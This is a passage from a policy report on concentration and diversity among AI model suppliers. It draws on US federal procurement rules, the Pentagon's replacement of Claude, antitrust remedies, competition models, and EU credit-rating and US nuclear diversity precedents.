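techUK, a trade association for technology companies, replied to such worries in *AI and the Sovereignty Dividend*, which it launched on 25 November 2026. The paper is about sovereignty, or how much control Britain keeps over technology that foreign companies largely own. techUK argues that financial firms do not need to own this technology to be sovereign. They need capability, control and choice, which it says also drive growth. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) describes recommendations on flexible procurement and supplier choice, with more competition in both AI and cloud computing.

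In effect, techUK is arguing for making diversity possible and letting firms decide whether they want it. Flexible contracts and more competitors would make suppliers easier to replace. techUK's preference for choice is unsurprising, since its members would rather compete for customers than face a cap on their sales, but that does not make the argument wrong.

Firms may, however, choose the same developers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76 per cent of the financial firms it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57 per cent Google's, 35 per cent Anthropic's and 15 per cent those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Since the first two figures add up to 133 per cent, at least 33 per cent of the firms must use both OpenAI and Google. Many firms therefore already use more than one developer without any rule requiring it, yet about three quarters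 still depend on OpenAI. How serious this is depends on what they use the models for, since a firm may write emails with one developer's model and assess borrowers with another's.

Supervisors have made similar choices. In the same survey, 48 per cent of regulators used OpenAI's models, and 65 per cent had internal workflows built on outside developers' models. A supervisor that examined a bank's loan decisions with the same model the bank had used to make them could miss the errors it was looking for.

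## The US government's purchases from several AI developers

A government can also diversify the AI it buys, usually without a new law. It can split an order among several developers, or require data formats that make it easier to change suppliers. If it is a large customer, its contracts may help other users too, because a supplier that makes its product easier to replace for one buyer may sell the same version to everyone.

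The US military had a similar policy for electronics from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it required that at least two factories be able to make each critical component, according to the blogger prue (2025) in *AI in Government*. prue suggests a similar rule for AI hardware, because most advanced models run on chips from one company, Nvidia. The precedent is less useful for AI models, because a second factory making the same part protects the buyer from a fire at the first, but not from a flaw in the part's design.

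### What the purchasing rules require

The main federal rules are in M-25-22, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. In the memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". The rules cover contracts that agencies put out to tender or renew from 30 September 2025.

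These contracts must include terms that reduce the risk of lock-in, where switching suppliers becomes too expensive, but agencies can choose the terms. They might require the supplier to train its successor, to provide data and models in a portable form, or to give the agency rights to code written under the contract. They can also favour bidders that avoid minimum spends and exclusive discounts. A developer is unlikely to hand over its main model, so an agency can usually take only its own data, instructions and test cases to another supplier. It must then find out how well the new model handles them.

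The memorandum makes suppliers easier to replace, but it does not require an agency to have more than one. An agency can buy everything from one developer and still comply if the contract is well written. The rules also exempt intelligence agencies, national security systems, and common commercial products with some AI built in, such as word processors. They therefore do not cover some of the most sensitive and most widespread uses of AI.

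The White House list of OMB memoranda up to June 2026 shows no replacement for M-25-22, but later rules have added conditions on how models behave. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to put its "unbiased AI" principles into contracts for language models. In October 2026, the Pentagon issued its own guidance on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Such terms may improve each model, but they could also make the models more alike if every developer trains its model to satisfy the same customer.

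The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, has written a standard clause for purchases of language models. It took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may suspend a model at any time, and that contractors must report within seven days any change that makes a model materially worse. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the model only up to 25 per cent of the affected order's value. On a $10 million order, the government would bear any cost above $2.5 million. The right to suspend a model is of little use to an agency with no other model ready.

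Some agencies have more than one AI tool. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, keeps access to four, according to Jamison (2026) in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*.

### Four contracts and one model

In 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI developers: OpenAI in June, and Anthropic, Google and xAI in July (Breaking Defense, 2025). The department would spend the full $800 million only if it exercised all its options.

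The stated aim of the purchases was to speed up the military's adoption of advanced AI for national security, according to the announcement reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. The department wanted the companies to help build AI agents for many kinds of mission.

These contracts looked diverse by value, since four equal shares give an HHI of 2,500. But Emil Michael, the department's chief technology official, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's Claude. If he was right, the HHI for actual use had been close to its maximum of 10,000. A purchaser can hold four contracts while its staff rely on one model, and counting contracts would not reveal that reliance.

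Michael called the reliance a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). His main reason was that the leading developer changes so often that a user with only one model may be left with an inferior one. This is again an argument about capability, and it could lead the department back to a single model whenever one developer has a clear lead.

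### How long it took to replace Claude

Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk. According to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026), the label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. On 6 March the Defense Department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

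That gave them until 2 September. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, Michael said that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The department therefore needed more than six months to move its classified work, even with great resources, a direct order from the top and existing contracts with three other developers.

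Some systems switched much faster. Michael said that work on Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system from the software company Palantir, had switched "months ago". This may be because Palantir connects the users to the models, so it can replace a model without each military unit rebuilding its own tools.

But this arrangement makes Maven's users depend on Palantir. If its software fails, they lose access to every model they reach through it, whoever developed them. The Pentagon has also made it easier to buy from Palantir without competition. *Palantir's no-bid pipeline just got bigger* (Wakeman, 2026) describes a $244 million memo that bypasses the usual process for justifying such purchases and urges agencies to find ways to work with the company. The department is therefore adding developers while relying more on one supplier. prue warned of this in 2025 and argued that the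 government needs variety among such contractors as well as among developers.

The cost of the switch is harder to judge, because Vincent's report of Michael's remarks includes no figure. Michael said the change had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that they found xAI's Grok faster than both. He had publicly defended the switch, so his remarks are weak evidence that nothing was lost, but they suggest that the replacements were usable.

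An anonymous official was less satisfied with the department's AI tools. Using Claude at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents or connect the AI to an inbox, and did not say that the replacement models were worse. A fair estimate of the burden of switching would include the work of rebuilding such connections as well as the price of the new model.

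The dispute was a test of an orderly departure, which was easier to handle than an outage because staff could keep using Claude while they prepared its replacements. If Claude had stopped working on 6 March, any task without a tested substitute would have stopped too. The lock-in rules in M-25-22 would not have helped with the classified systems, because national security systems are exempt.

The courts have disagreed about how far the exclusion may go. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down wider measures that required other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and barred military contractors from unrelated business with it. The judge left the department free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, ruling under a different law, upheld the department's exclusion of Anthropic (Reuters, *US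 appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

The effect of an exclusion on diversity depends heavily on its scope. If one department drops one of four equal suppliers, its HHI rises from 2,500 to about 3,300, but other agencies can still use the developer. A government-wide ban would remove that developer from every agency at once. A buyer that insists on "any lawful use" also keeps only developers that accept that term, so its remaining suppliers will be more alike in what they allow their models to do.

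### Security against variety

Other rules narrow the choice by country. M-25-22 tells agencies to maximize their use of American AI, and the first draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went further. It defined American systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the draft would have banned foreign systems from contract work, along with any components that non-US entities had developed or controlled. This would have excluded French models as well as Chinese ones. Yet the same draft contained terms against lock-in, which work best when there are many alternatives.

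Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to a later draft, partly because it might have excluded open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause is more lenient towards fully open models, whose code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are all public. Contractors do not have to pass the rules on foreign control down to suppliers of these models. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that this exception does not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but not the training code and data.

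In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China compares these models to Huawei's network equipment. Small carriers had installed that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model could be harder to remove, because companies can download it, rename it and build it into other products without revealing where it came from.

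The chairmen have a good argument for acting before agencies become dependent. They also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Variety does not help an agency if the model that adds it has a hidden weakness that an adversary can exploit. But a ban on federal use would address only some of the dangers in the report. One example is a series of breaches at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The attacker could have downloaded that model regardless of what software the banks had bought.

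A ban also reduces the diversity of models available, by an amount that depends on how different the excluded models are. Suppose an agency can draw on four American models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. By the formula given earlier, they are worth 1.43 independent models. If a Chinese model's errors are just as correlated with theirs, adding it raises the number only to 1.47, so a ban would lose almost nothing. If its errors are independent of theirs, the number rises to 2.05, and a ban would lose about 30 per cent of that.

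The report gives some reason to expect the smaller loss. It concludes that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models, and a model trained on another model's answers may learn some of that model's mistakes. This remains a guess until someone compares the models' errors directly.

A ban would also remove a protection against losing a supplier. An agency that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep using it even if the developer closes or cuts off access. The chairmen note that the United States lacks an open-weight model that competes on both price and performance. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress is considering a bill to promote American open-weight models. If these become good enough, the government could have this protection without relying on China, so it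 makes sense to develop them before the ban greatly reduces the choice of models.

### A spare model or a second opinion

The Pentagon has contracts with several developers, but Michael described models with "different attributes depending on the mission", which suggests that staff choose one model for each task rather than run several on the same decision. For critical decisions, prue proposes "ensemble governance", in which officials would compare the outputs of several different models before acting.

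Suppose an agency screens benefit claims with a model that wrongly refuses 100 of every 1,000 valid claims and is available 99 per cent of the time. A second model has the same error rate and availability. The two models' outages are independent, but their errors have a correlation of 0.6, in the simple model used earlier for the five lenders. If the agency runs both on every claim, an official reviews the claims on which they disagree.

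| Arrangement | Share of time in service | Valid claims refused without review, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 99% | 100 |
| One model, with the second ready as a spare | 99.99% | 100 |
| Both models on every claim, stopping if either is down | 98.01% | 64 |
| Both models on every claim, continuing with one if the other is down | 99.99% | about 65 |

A spare model nearly eliminates outages but does not help a claimant whom the first model misjudges. A second opinion from another model helps some of these claimants, but it makes outages more common unless the agency can keep working with one model when the other is down. A spare must be ready to take over immediately, so a contract with a developer does not protect against outages if the agency has never tested the developer's model or approved it for its network.

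A third arrangement gives different offices different models. This limits how many claimants one faulty update or attack can harm, but each claimant still depends on a single model.

Second opinions take staff time. In the example, officials would review 72 of every 1,000 valid claims and could correct 36 of the first model's 100 errors. If the two models' errors were independent, officials would have to review 180 claims but could correct 90 of the 100 errors. A majority vote among three or more models would save some of this work, but it would also miss errors that most of the models share.

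Federal agencies are well placed to find out how much their models' errors overlap. M-25-22 directs them to test AI systems before buying, as far as practicable. Independent evaluations must use data the agency has defined, which suppliers should not be able to see. The memorandum does not direct agencies to compare which cases different models get wrong, but an agency that gave every bidder the same test could do so with little extra work. It might find that a slightly less accurate model gave a better second opinion. Suppose one candidate for the second model wrongly refused 100 valid claims, 64 of which the first model had also refused, while a less accurate candidate wrongly refused 120 but shared only 30 with the first. If claims refused by both models were not reviewed, choosing the less accurate candidate would reduce the number of valid claims refused without review from 64 to 30.

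## Antitrust as a route to more varied models

A large buyer can spread its orders only among existing models, but antitrust law and other rules against monopoly might change which models developers build. Supporters of using these rules against monoculture argue that a few firms control the chips, computing, data and models behind most AI products, so buyers depend on the same systems even when they buy from different sellers. If governments broke that control, the argument goes, more developers could enter the market, and their models would differ. There is good evidence of concentration, but much less evidence that new developers' models would differ.

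### From concentrated inputs to shared models

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models (including the data behind them) and applications. Companies often launch new applications, but most depend on a small group of firms in the layers below. When they wrote the paper, ChatGPT ran an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud, using chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made.

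Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two thirds of the cloud market in 2024, according to *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024). Nvidia and TSMC each had an estimated 80 to 95 per cent of its part of the market for the most advanced chips. Von Thun and Hanley also describe a feedback loop in which a popular AI service improves by learning from its users' data and so attracts more users. Both researchers work for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly.

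Control of one layer of the AI supply chain can extend to the next. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes how OpenAI got cheap computing from Microsoft in return for billions of dollars in cloud commitments and a share of OpenAI's future revenue. In a submission on US AI policy, the Open Markets Institute warns that such concentration can create single points of failure.

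The market for models is a weaker example of monopoly. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) found fierce competition among the leading developers of large general models. Concentration in chips and cloud computing mainly increases the risk of shared outages. It affects shared errors only indirectly, by limiting who can afford to train a model.

### The proposed remedies

Narechania and Sitaraman want rules that apply before any harm occurs, like those for railways and telephone networks. Their main proposal is structural separation, under which a cloud company could not also sell models or applications. A 1906 US law similarly barred railways from carrying most goods made by companies in which they had a stake. Such a rule is fairly easy to enforce, because regulators only have to check whether a company is in the forbidden business.

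A milder alternative is a duty of equal access. A cloud company could keep its own models but would have to serve rival developers on the same terms, at published and perhaps regulated prices. Regulators could place the same duty on makers of chips and on developers of models, though they would find it harder to detect unfair treatment than to enforce a separation. Narechania and Sitaraman also propose:

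- interoperability rules, such as a common interface that would let an application switch from one developer's model to another's;
- public cloud computing and public datasets, as alternatives to the large companies' services;
- cooperatives, which their users would own and control;
- subsidies for new and smaller firms.

Von Thun and Hanley propose many of the same measures but give competition authorities a larger role. They want authorities to be able to make the largest technology companies sell their cloud businesses, and suggest separating models from operating systems, and chips from cloud services. They also propose cancelling exclusive partnerships that unfairly limit competition and giving customers the right to move their data to another supplier.

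Among these remedies, equal access to computing could help a developer with an unusual design train its model. A common interface would make models easier to replace, but would not make their errors less alike. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that regulators could require competitors to use federated learning, in which many firms train one shared model while each keeps its own data. Small firms would gain from improvements that only the largest can now afford, but models might become more alike because all the firms would rely on the same one.

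Governments have so far mostly adopted the milder measures. The United States committed $52.7 billion to its chip industry in 2022, and Japan was building a public supercomputer for AI companies when Narechania and Sitaraman wrote. Germany has used a 2021 law to designate Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft as companies of special importance for competition, a designation that lets its competition authority prohibit particular practices.

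The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts what dominant platforms, called gatekeepers, may do. In June 2026 the European Commission said that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should become gatekeepers (EUbusiness, *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules*, 2026). Both fall short of the Act's thresholds for users and revenue, but they are the EU's two largest cloud providers (The News International, *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). If they are designated, the Commission could require them to unbundle services and work with rivals' systems (Telecompaper, *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*). At the start of October the decision was still a draft, which the Commission planned to adopt in November (Stan, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, 2026).

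Von Thun and Hanley pointed out in 2024 that the Act's list of regulated services included cloud computing but not foundation models, and asked the Commission to add them. No government appears to have forced a cloud company to give up its AI models.

### What merger law can limit

Merger control is the part of antitrust most like a concentration limit, because it uses market shares. Besides the presumption for highly concentrated markets, the guidelines of the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) contain a second presumption of harm, which applies if the merged firm would have more than 30 per cent of the market and the merger adds more than 100 points to the HHI. The companies can rebut either presumption with evidence.

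The current guidelines date from 2023. Under the previous version, a merger had to leave the index above 2,500 and add more than 200 points to trigger the presumption, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Andrew Ferguson, FTC chairman under President Trump, kept the stricter thresholds in effect. The guidelines don't bind judges, but judges have cited the presumption. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) found that almost all written opinions citing the new guidelines did so for principles that earlier versions also contained.

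A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If a developer with 40 per cent of a market buys a rival with 5 per cent, the index rises by 400 points, so the presumption applies. Buying a start-up with 1 per cent adds only 80 points, and the agencies would need other grounds to object. Yet the start-up may matter more for variety than the larger rival if it trains its models in an unusual way.

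Large companies can also absorb or influence a developer without a conventional merger. Von Thun and Hanley describe how Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of the developer Inflection. The European Commission concluded that this was a merger but could not investigate it, because it fell below the EU's thresholds. Britain's competition authority dropped its investigation of Amazon's partnership with Anthropic because Anthropic's turnover was too low.

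The EU is revising its merger guidelines and aimed to finish the reforms by the end of 2026, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*. The draft guidelines give more weight to efficiencies, according to Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*. This could make some mergers easier to defend.

Merger law does not restrain a developer that grows by winning customers. Suppose one of five equal suppliers releases a much better model and takes 60 per cent of the market, leaving the others with 10 per cent each. The HHI doubles from 2,000 to 4,000, but there is no merger to block. A large share alone does not violate the US law against monopolisation. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court distinguished the wilful pursuit of monopoly power from growth due to "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".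 EU law similarly allows a firm to hold a dominant position but prohibits abusing it.

Antitrust law does not punish a firm for winning customers with a better product, because a firm that expected punishment for winning would have less reason to improve its product. Antitrust therefore cannot prevent the simplest kind of monoculture, in which every bank chooses the same model because it is the best.

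Even when a firm breaks the law, an antitrust case can take years. The European Commission took seven years to decide that Google had favoured its own shopping service, and the appeals lasted until 2024. AI developers would probably replace a disputed model several times in that period.

### Whether competition makes outputs more varied

Suppose antitrust made AI markets more competitive. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, uses game theory to study whether competition makes what people produce with AI more varied. In the model, *n* producers each use an AI tool to make one item, such as an advertisement, which can be one of many types. Type *k* is worth *d*ₖ to its only producer. If *C*ₖ producers make that type, each receives *d*ₖ/*s*(*C*ₖ), where *s* grows with the number of producers. In the simplest case, *s*(*x*) = *x*, so they share the value equally.

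Users can make an AI tool's outputs more or less predictable by adjusting their instructions or settings, but they cannot change how the tool ranks possible outputs. This limit leads to monoculture because two users of the same tool tend to get similar results.

In an example with two producers and two types, worth 3 and 2, each producer receives 1.5 if both always make the better type, and either could receive 2 by switching to the other type. If each instead makes the better type with probability *p*, a producer receives on average 3(1 − *p*/2) from making the better type and 2(1 − (1 − *p*)/2) from making the other. These are equal at equilibrium, which gives *p* = 4/5.

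Society benefits most when each type has at least one producer. The expected value of the types that at least one producer makes is 3(1 − (1 − *p*)²) + 2(1 − *p*²), which is highest at *p* = 3/5.

| Behaviour of the two producers | *p* | Chance that both make the same type | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ignore competition | 1 | 100% | 3.0 |
| Equilibrium under competition | 4/5 | 68% | 3.6 |
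| Social optimum, if both use the same odds | 3/5 | 52% | 3.8 |

Raghavan proves that this pattern is general. Outputs become more varied as the number of producers or the penalty for similarity increases, but competition never makes them more varied than the social optimum. A producer who makes the popular type takes some of its value from rivals and has no incentive to consider their loss. The shortfall is limited because the best possible outcome is worth at most twice as much as any equilibrium. But Raghavan notes that the model omits some benefits of variety to people outside the market, so the shortfall could be larger.

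The competitors in this model are users of AI, and their outputs become more varied even if they all use the same tool. When users can also choose between tools, developers compete too. Unless a tool ranks every output perfectly, a different tool can attract some of its users once enough users are competing. A tool that performs worse in isolation may even become more popular.

Raghavan tested these predictions with a word game, Scattergories, in which players name something in a given category that begins with a given letter. Players who gave the same answer shared the point. Of the six small language models tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 did best alone, giving a valid answer 92 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for Microsoft's Phi 3.5. But Phi 3.5 had a wider range of valid answers and earned more when many players competed. Given a choice between the two, a single player preferred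 Llama 3.1, while most players in larger games preferred Phi 3.5.

In a second experiment, producers chose among four image generators to make app icons, and the one whose icon came closest to the customer's target won. As the number of producers grew, they spread across more generators and their icons became more varied, though less varied than would have been optimal. In both experiments, users had a reason to choose a different tool, but the tools already existed, so the experiments do not show whether developers would build more varied models in response.

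### Why rivals may still build similar models

Raghavan's result applies only where similar output hurts the people using the tools. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems. They have little reason to avoid writing the same problems as other teachers until somebody publishes the answers.

The effect of competition is less clear in lending. If every bank refuses the same creditworthy borrowers, a bank with a different model could win all of them as customers. But refused applicants never get the chance to repay, so the banks may not notice their mistake. The harm falls mostly on the applicants, who do not choose the model.

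Developers also compete on the same benchmarks, standard tests that usually score each model in isolation. A developer's score rises when its model answers one more question correctly, but not when the model's mistakes differ from those of rival models. If every developer fixes the weaknesses these tests reveal, their models may still share the ones the tests miss. Training on the same data can also leave models with the same weaknesses.

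Competing for the same customers also pushes developers towards similar models. Suppose 80 per cent of the demand for loan-screening models comes from banks that lend to salaried workers and 20 per cent from banks that lend to seasonal workers. Each developer can serve only one group well, and developers serving the same group share its demand equally. Two developers will both serve the first group, because each gets 40 per cent of the market there and would get only 20 per cent by switching. Three developers will also all serve the first group. A fourth would get 20 per cent either way, and only a fifth would do better by specialising in seasonal workers.

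More firms can therefore lead to more varied models, but perhaps only after several similar firms have entered. The cost of training a leading model may keep the market from reaching that point. If 20 per cent of sales does not cover the cost, nobody will build the model for seasonal workers, however open the market is. Cheaper access to computing could make that model worth building, which is the best argument for using the antitrust remedies to increase variety. The case for adding more developers of the same kind is weaker, since Korinek and Vipra found that the leading developers already compete fiercely.

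### Open-weight models and shared foundations

Open-weight models seem to increase competition without a lawsuit. Anyone can download one, train it further and sell the result, so a small company can enter the market without paying to build a model from scratch. But if many companies start from the same base model, their products may share its mistakes.

Such models also leave much of the industry as it is. Narechania and Sitaraman give four reasons to doubt that open-source models will cure concentration:

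- "Open" covers many degrees of access, and some licences prevent users from competing with the owner.
- The chip and cloud markets remain concentrated.
- Companies that build on open models still depend on the large firms that control those markets, and these firms can favour their own products.
- A dominant firm can use openness to strengthen its position, as Google did with the Android phone system.

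A shared base model is a further problem, and market shares may not reveal it. A developer that gives its model away may have no sales, so an index based on sales would omit it even if every product in the market used its model. Merger control would not apply either, because downloading a model is not an acquisition.

Further training adds more variety the more it changes the base model's errors. Suppose two products share a base model and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The formula for the effective number of independent models gives 1.11 for the pair and only 1.22 for ten such products. If five of the ten moved to a second base model, and errors had a correlation of 0.4 between the two groups, the figure would be 1.61. In this example, adding a second base model increases independence much more than adding eight products to the first.

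In Raghavan's word game, two of the six models, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, came from Meta, and their answers appeared more alike than those of other pairs. Llama 3.2 was the weaker of the two at every level of competition, but some players still chose it when enough were competing. This suggests that related models can differ enough to be useful, at least in a game that rewards unusual answers. But these were two separate releases from one developer, so they are weak evidence about products that other companies make from a single base model.

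Whether an open-weight model reduces variety depends on what its users would have done without it. A small company might have rented a closed model that many competitors also rent. Using the open model instead gives it more freedom to change how its product behaves, and adds a second base model to the market. A larger company might have trained its own model from scratch. If it decides the free one is good enough, the market gains a cheaper product but loses an independently trained model.

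## Older rules that require diversity: credit ratings and nuclear protection systems

Antitrust law lets developers decide whether their models differ, but two older sets of rules pursue variety more directly. Since 2013 the European Union has encouraged companies that borrow on financial markets to consider credit rating agencies other than the three dominant ones. Since 1993 US regulators have required the designers of nuclear plants to plan for a fault that disables every copy of a digital safety system at once. Neither set was written for AI, but both have been in force long enough to judge how well they work.

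### Second opinions on debt

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower, called the issuer, usually chooses and pays the agency, while investors, banks and insurers rely on the rating. S&P, Moody's and Fitch dominate the market. The European Commission's *Alternative tools to external credit ratings* (2016) warns that such concentration endangers financial stability if agencies watch one another and publish similar opinions. It says they did this in the financial and sovereign debt crises.

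The EU first regulated the agencies in 2009, through Regulation 1060/2009. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) amended it, adding three measures:

- Issuers of structured finance products, which are securities backed by a pool of loans such as mortgages, must obtain ratings from two agencies.
- An agency may rate new re-securitisations, which are built out of other structured products, from the same originator for only four years. Another agency must then take over.
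- An issuer that plans to use two or more agencies must consider appointing one with no more than 10 per cent of the EU market. If it appoints none, it must document this.

The legislators expected rotation to bring "more diversity to the assessment of creditworthiness". They limited it to re-securitisations because a new agency needs time and money to learn about a borrower, and frequent changes could make ratings worse. The credit risk of a re-securitisation is largely unique to each deal, so less knowledge is lost when the agency changes. Small agencies are exempt, and so are originators that already use at least four agencies for enough of their products. In 2016 the Commission reported that rotation had not yet been applied, so its effects could not be evaluated.

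The 10 per cent rule was instead meant to increase competition. It is the easiest of the three to evaluate because ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, publishes the agencies' market shares every year.

### Market shares before and after

In 2012, the last full year before the amendments, S&P and Moody's together had more than 70 per cent of the EU market by revenue and Fitch had almost 18 per cent, according to a Financial Mirror column by Keogh. The table shows later shares from the Commission and from ESMA's *CRA Market Share Report* (2025). For Britain, which kept the 10 per cent rule after leaving the EU, it uses shares from the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*. The HHI values are calculated from these shares.

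| Market and year | S&P | Moody's | Fitch | All three | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2014 | 40.4% | 34.7% | 16.8% | 91.9% | about 3,120 |
| EU, 2024 | 50.4% | 29.6% | 11.8% | 91.9% | about 3,570 |
| UK, 2024 | 34.9% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 91.6% | at least 2,830 |

The three agencies' combined share of the EU market was the same in 2024 as in 2014, but the HHI rose because S&P grew at the expense of the other two. Part of that rise may be due to Britain leaving the EU, since Fitch is much stronger in Britain. The other 16 agencies or groups on ESMA's latest list together have about 8 per cent of the market, and the largest of them, DBRS, has 2 per cent.

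Fitch's decline also exposes a weakness in the threshold. If its share falls by another two percentage points, Fitch will count as a small agency. An issuer that has always used S&P and Fitch will then satisfy the rule without changing anything.

### Why the 10 per cent rule did so little

ESMA's *The market for small credit rating agencies in the EU* (2021) examined every rating reported since mid-2015. Of the 31,518 financial instruments rated by two or more agencies, 30,948 (98 per cent) had no rating from a small agency. Small agencies worked mostly in local markets where issuers wanted only one rating. ESMA concluded that the rule did not seem to have changed the situation it was meant to remedy.

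An issuer can comply by considering a small agency, rejecting it and recording the decision. Even this duty was hard to enforce. National authorities rather than ESMA supervise it, and ESMA counted 4,169 issuers that should have had such a record. Mondaq's *Revisiting ESMA's 2023 CRA Market Share Report* quotes ESMA guidance that attributes the slow start to uncertainty about which issuers the rule covered and how they should document their decision.

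The Commission's explanation has more to do with the market. Issuers want the agencies that most investors recognise, and investors want the agencies that cover most issuers, so a new agency struggles to attract either. Public bodies added to the problem. In 2016 the European Central Bank recognised only four agencies, including DBRS, when deciding which assets to accept as security for its loans. This made a rating from any other small agency less useful to issuers.

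The compulsory second rating for structured products seems to have worked better. The Commission found that more agencies were rating these products and that issuers were turning to small agencies as well as large ones. In September 2025 DBRS rated 19.5 per cent of structured instruments, far above its share of revenue. DBRS was already in this market before 2013, so its share may not be due entirely to the rule.

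ESMA also simulated two stricter versions of the 10 per cent rule and measured concentration with an HHI based on the number of ratings. Across 140 national markets for particular products, the average HHI was 3,707 under the existing rule in mid-2021. It would have been 2,231 if every issuer that used two agencies had been required to include a small one, and 1,586 if every issuer had also been required to obtain two ratings.

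These reductions follow almost directly from the assumptions. In the first simulation, an issuer with two large agencies replaces one with a small agency. If every bond had two ratings from large agencies, small agencies would immediately gain half of all ratings. The simulation leaves out the time small agencies would need to hire analysts and build systems, and it does not estimate how accurate their ratings would be. The Commission had warned in 2016 that forcing issuers to use agencies they would not otherwise choose could have unintended consequences.

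Market share is also a poor measure of how many opinions investors can consult, and it may understate the number. The German agency Scope earns 1.2 per cent of the revenue but rates 33 per cent of corporate instruments and 40 per cent of sovereign and public ones. These coverage figures include ratings that issuers did not request. ESMA's study did not compare how often the agencies made the same mistakes, so it does not show whether their opinions are independent. The legislators acknowledged that an agency paid by the issuer has a reason to be generous, and hiring a second agency on the same terms does not remove that reason.

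The compulsory multi-vendor strategy dropped from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act was, like the 10 per cent rule, only a duty to explain. The record of the 10 per cent rule suggests that the strategy would also have moved little business to smaller suppliers.

### Why identical safety systems fail together

A nuclear reactor has a protection system that shuts it down when a measurement such as pressure leaves the safe range. The system has several redundant parts, so it still works if a random fault disables one of them. In older analog equipment, engineers could usually assume that any shared failure would come from a slow process such as corrosion. Software changed this, because an unusual condition in the plant can trigger the same defect in every identical copy at once.

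*Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) guidance for its staff, calls this a common-cause failure. It traces the concern to before digital systems were common. In 1969 the NRC's predecessor asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for such failures. US design criteria also require two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction. The two must work on different principles, and one must use control rods. A second set of control rods from another manufacturer would not satisfy this diversity requirement.

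In 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy for digital systems. Applicants had to assess the whole plant and analyze every accident in its safety report as if a common failure had also occurred. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing either that function or another that would protect the plant. Applicants had to document why the same failure was unlikely to affect the diverse means too. Operators also needed separate controls in the main control room.

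### What counts as a different design

In 1994 the NRC published Preckshot's guide to this analysis, *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*. The guide distinguishes six kinds of diversity and ranks the ways of achieving each.

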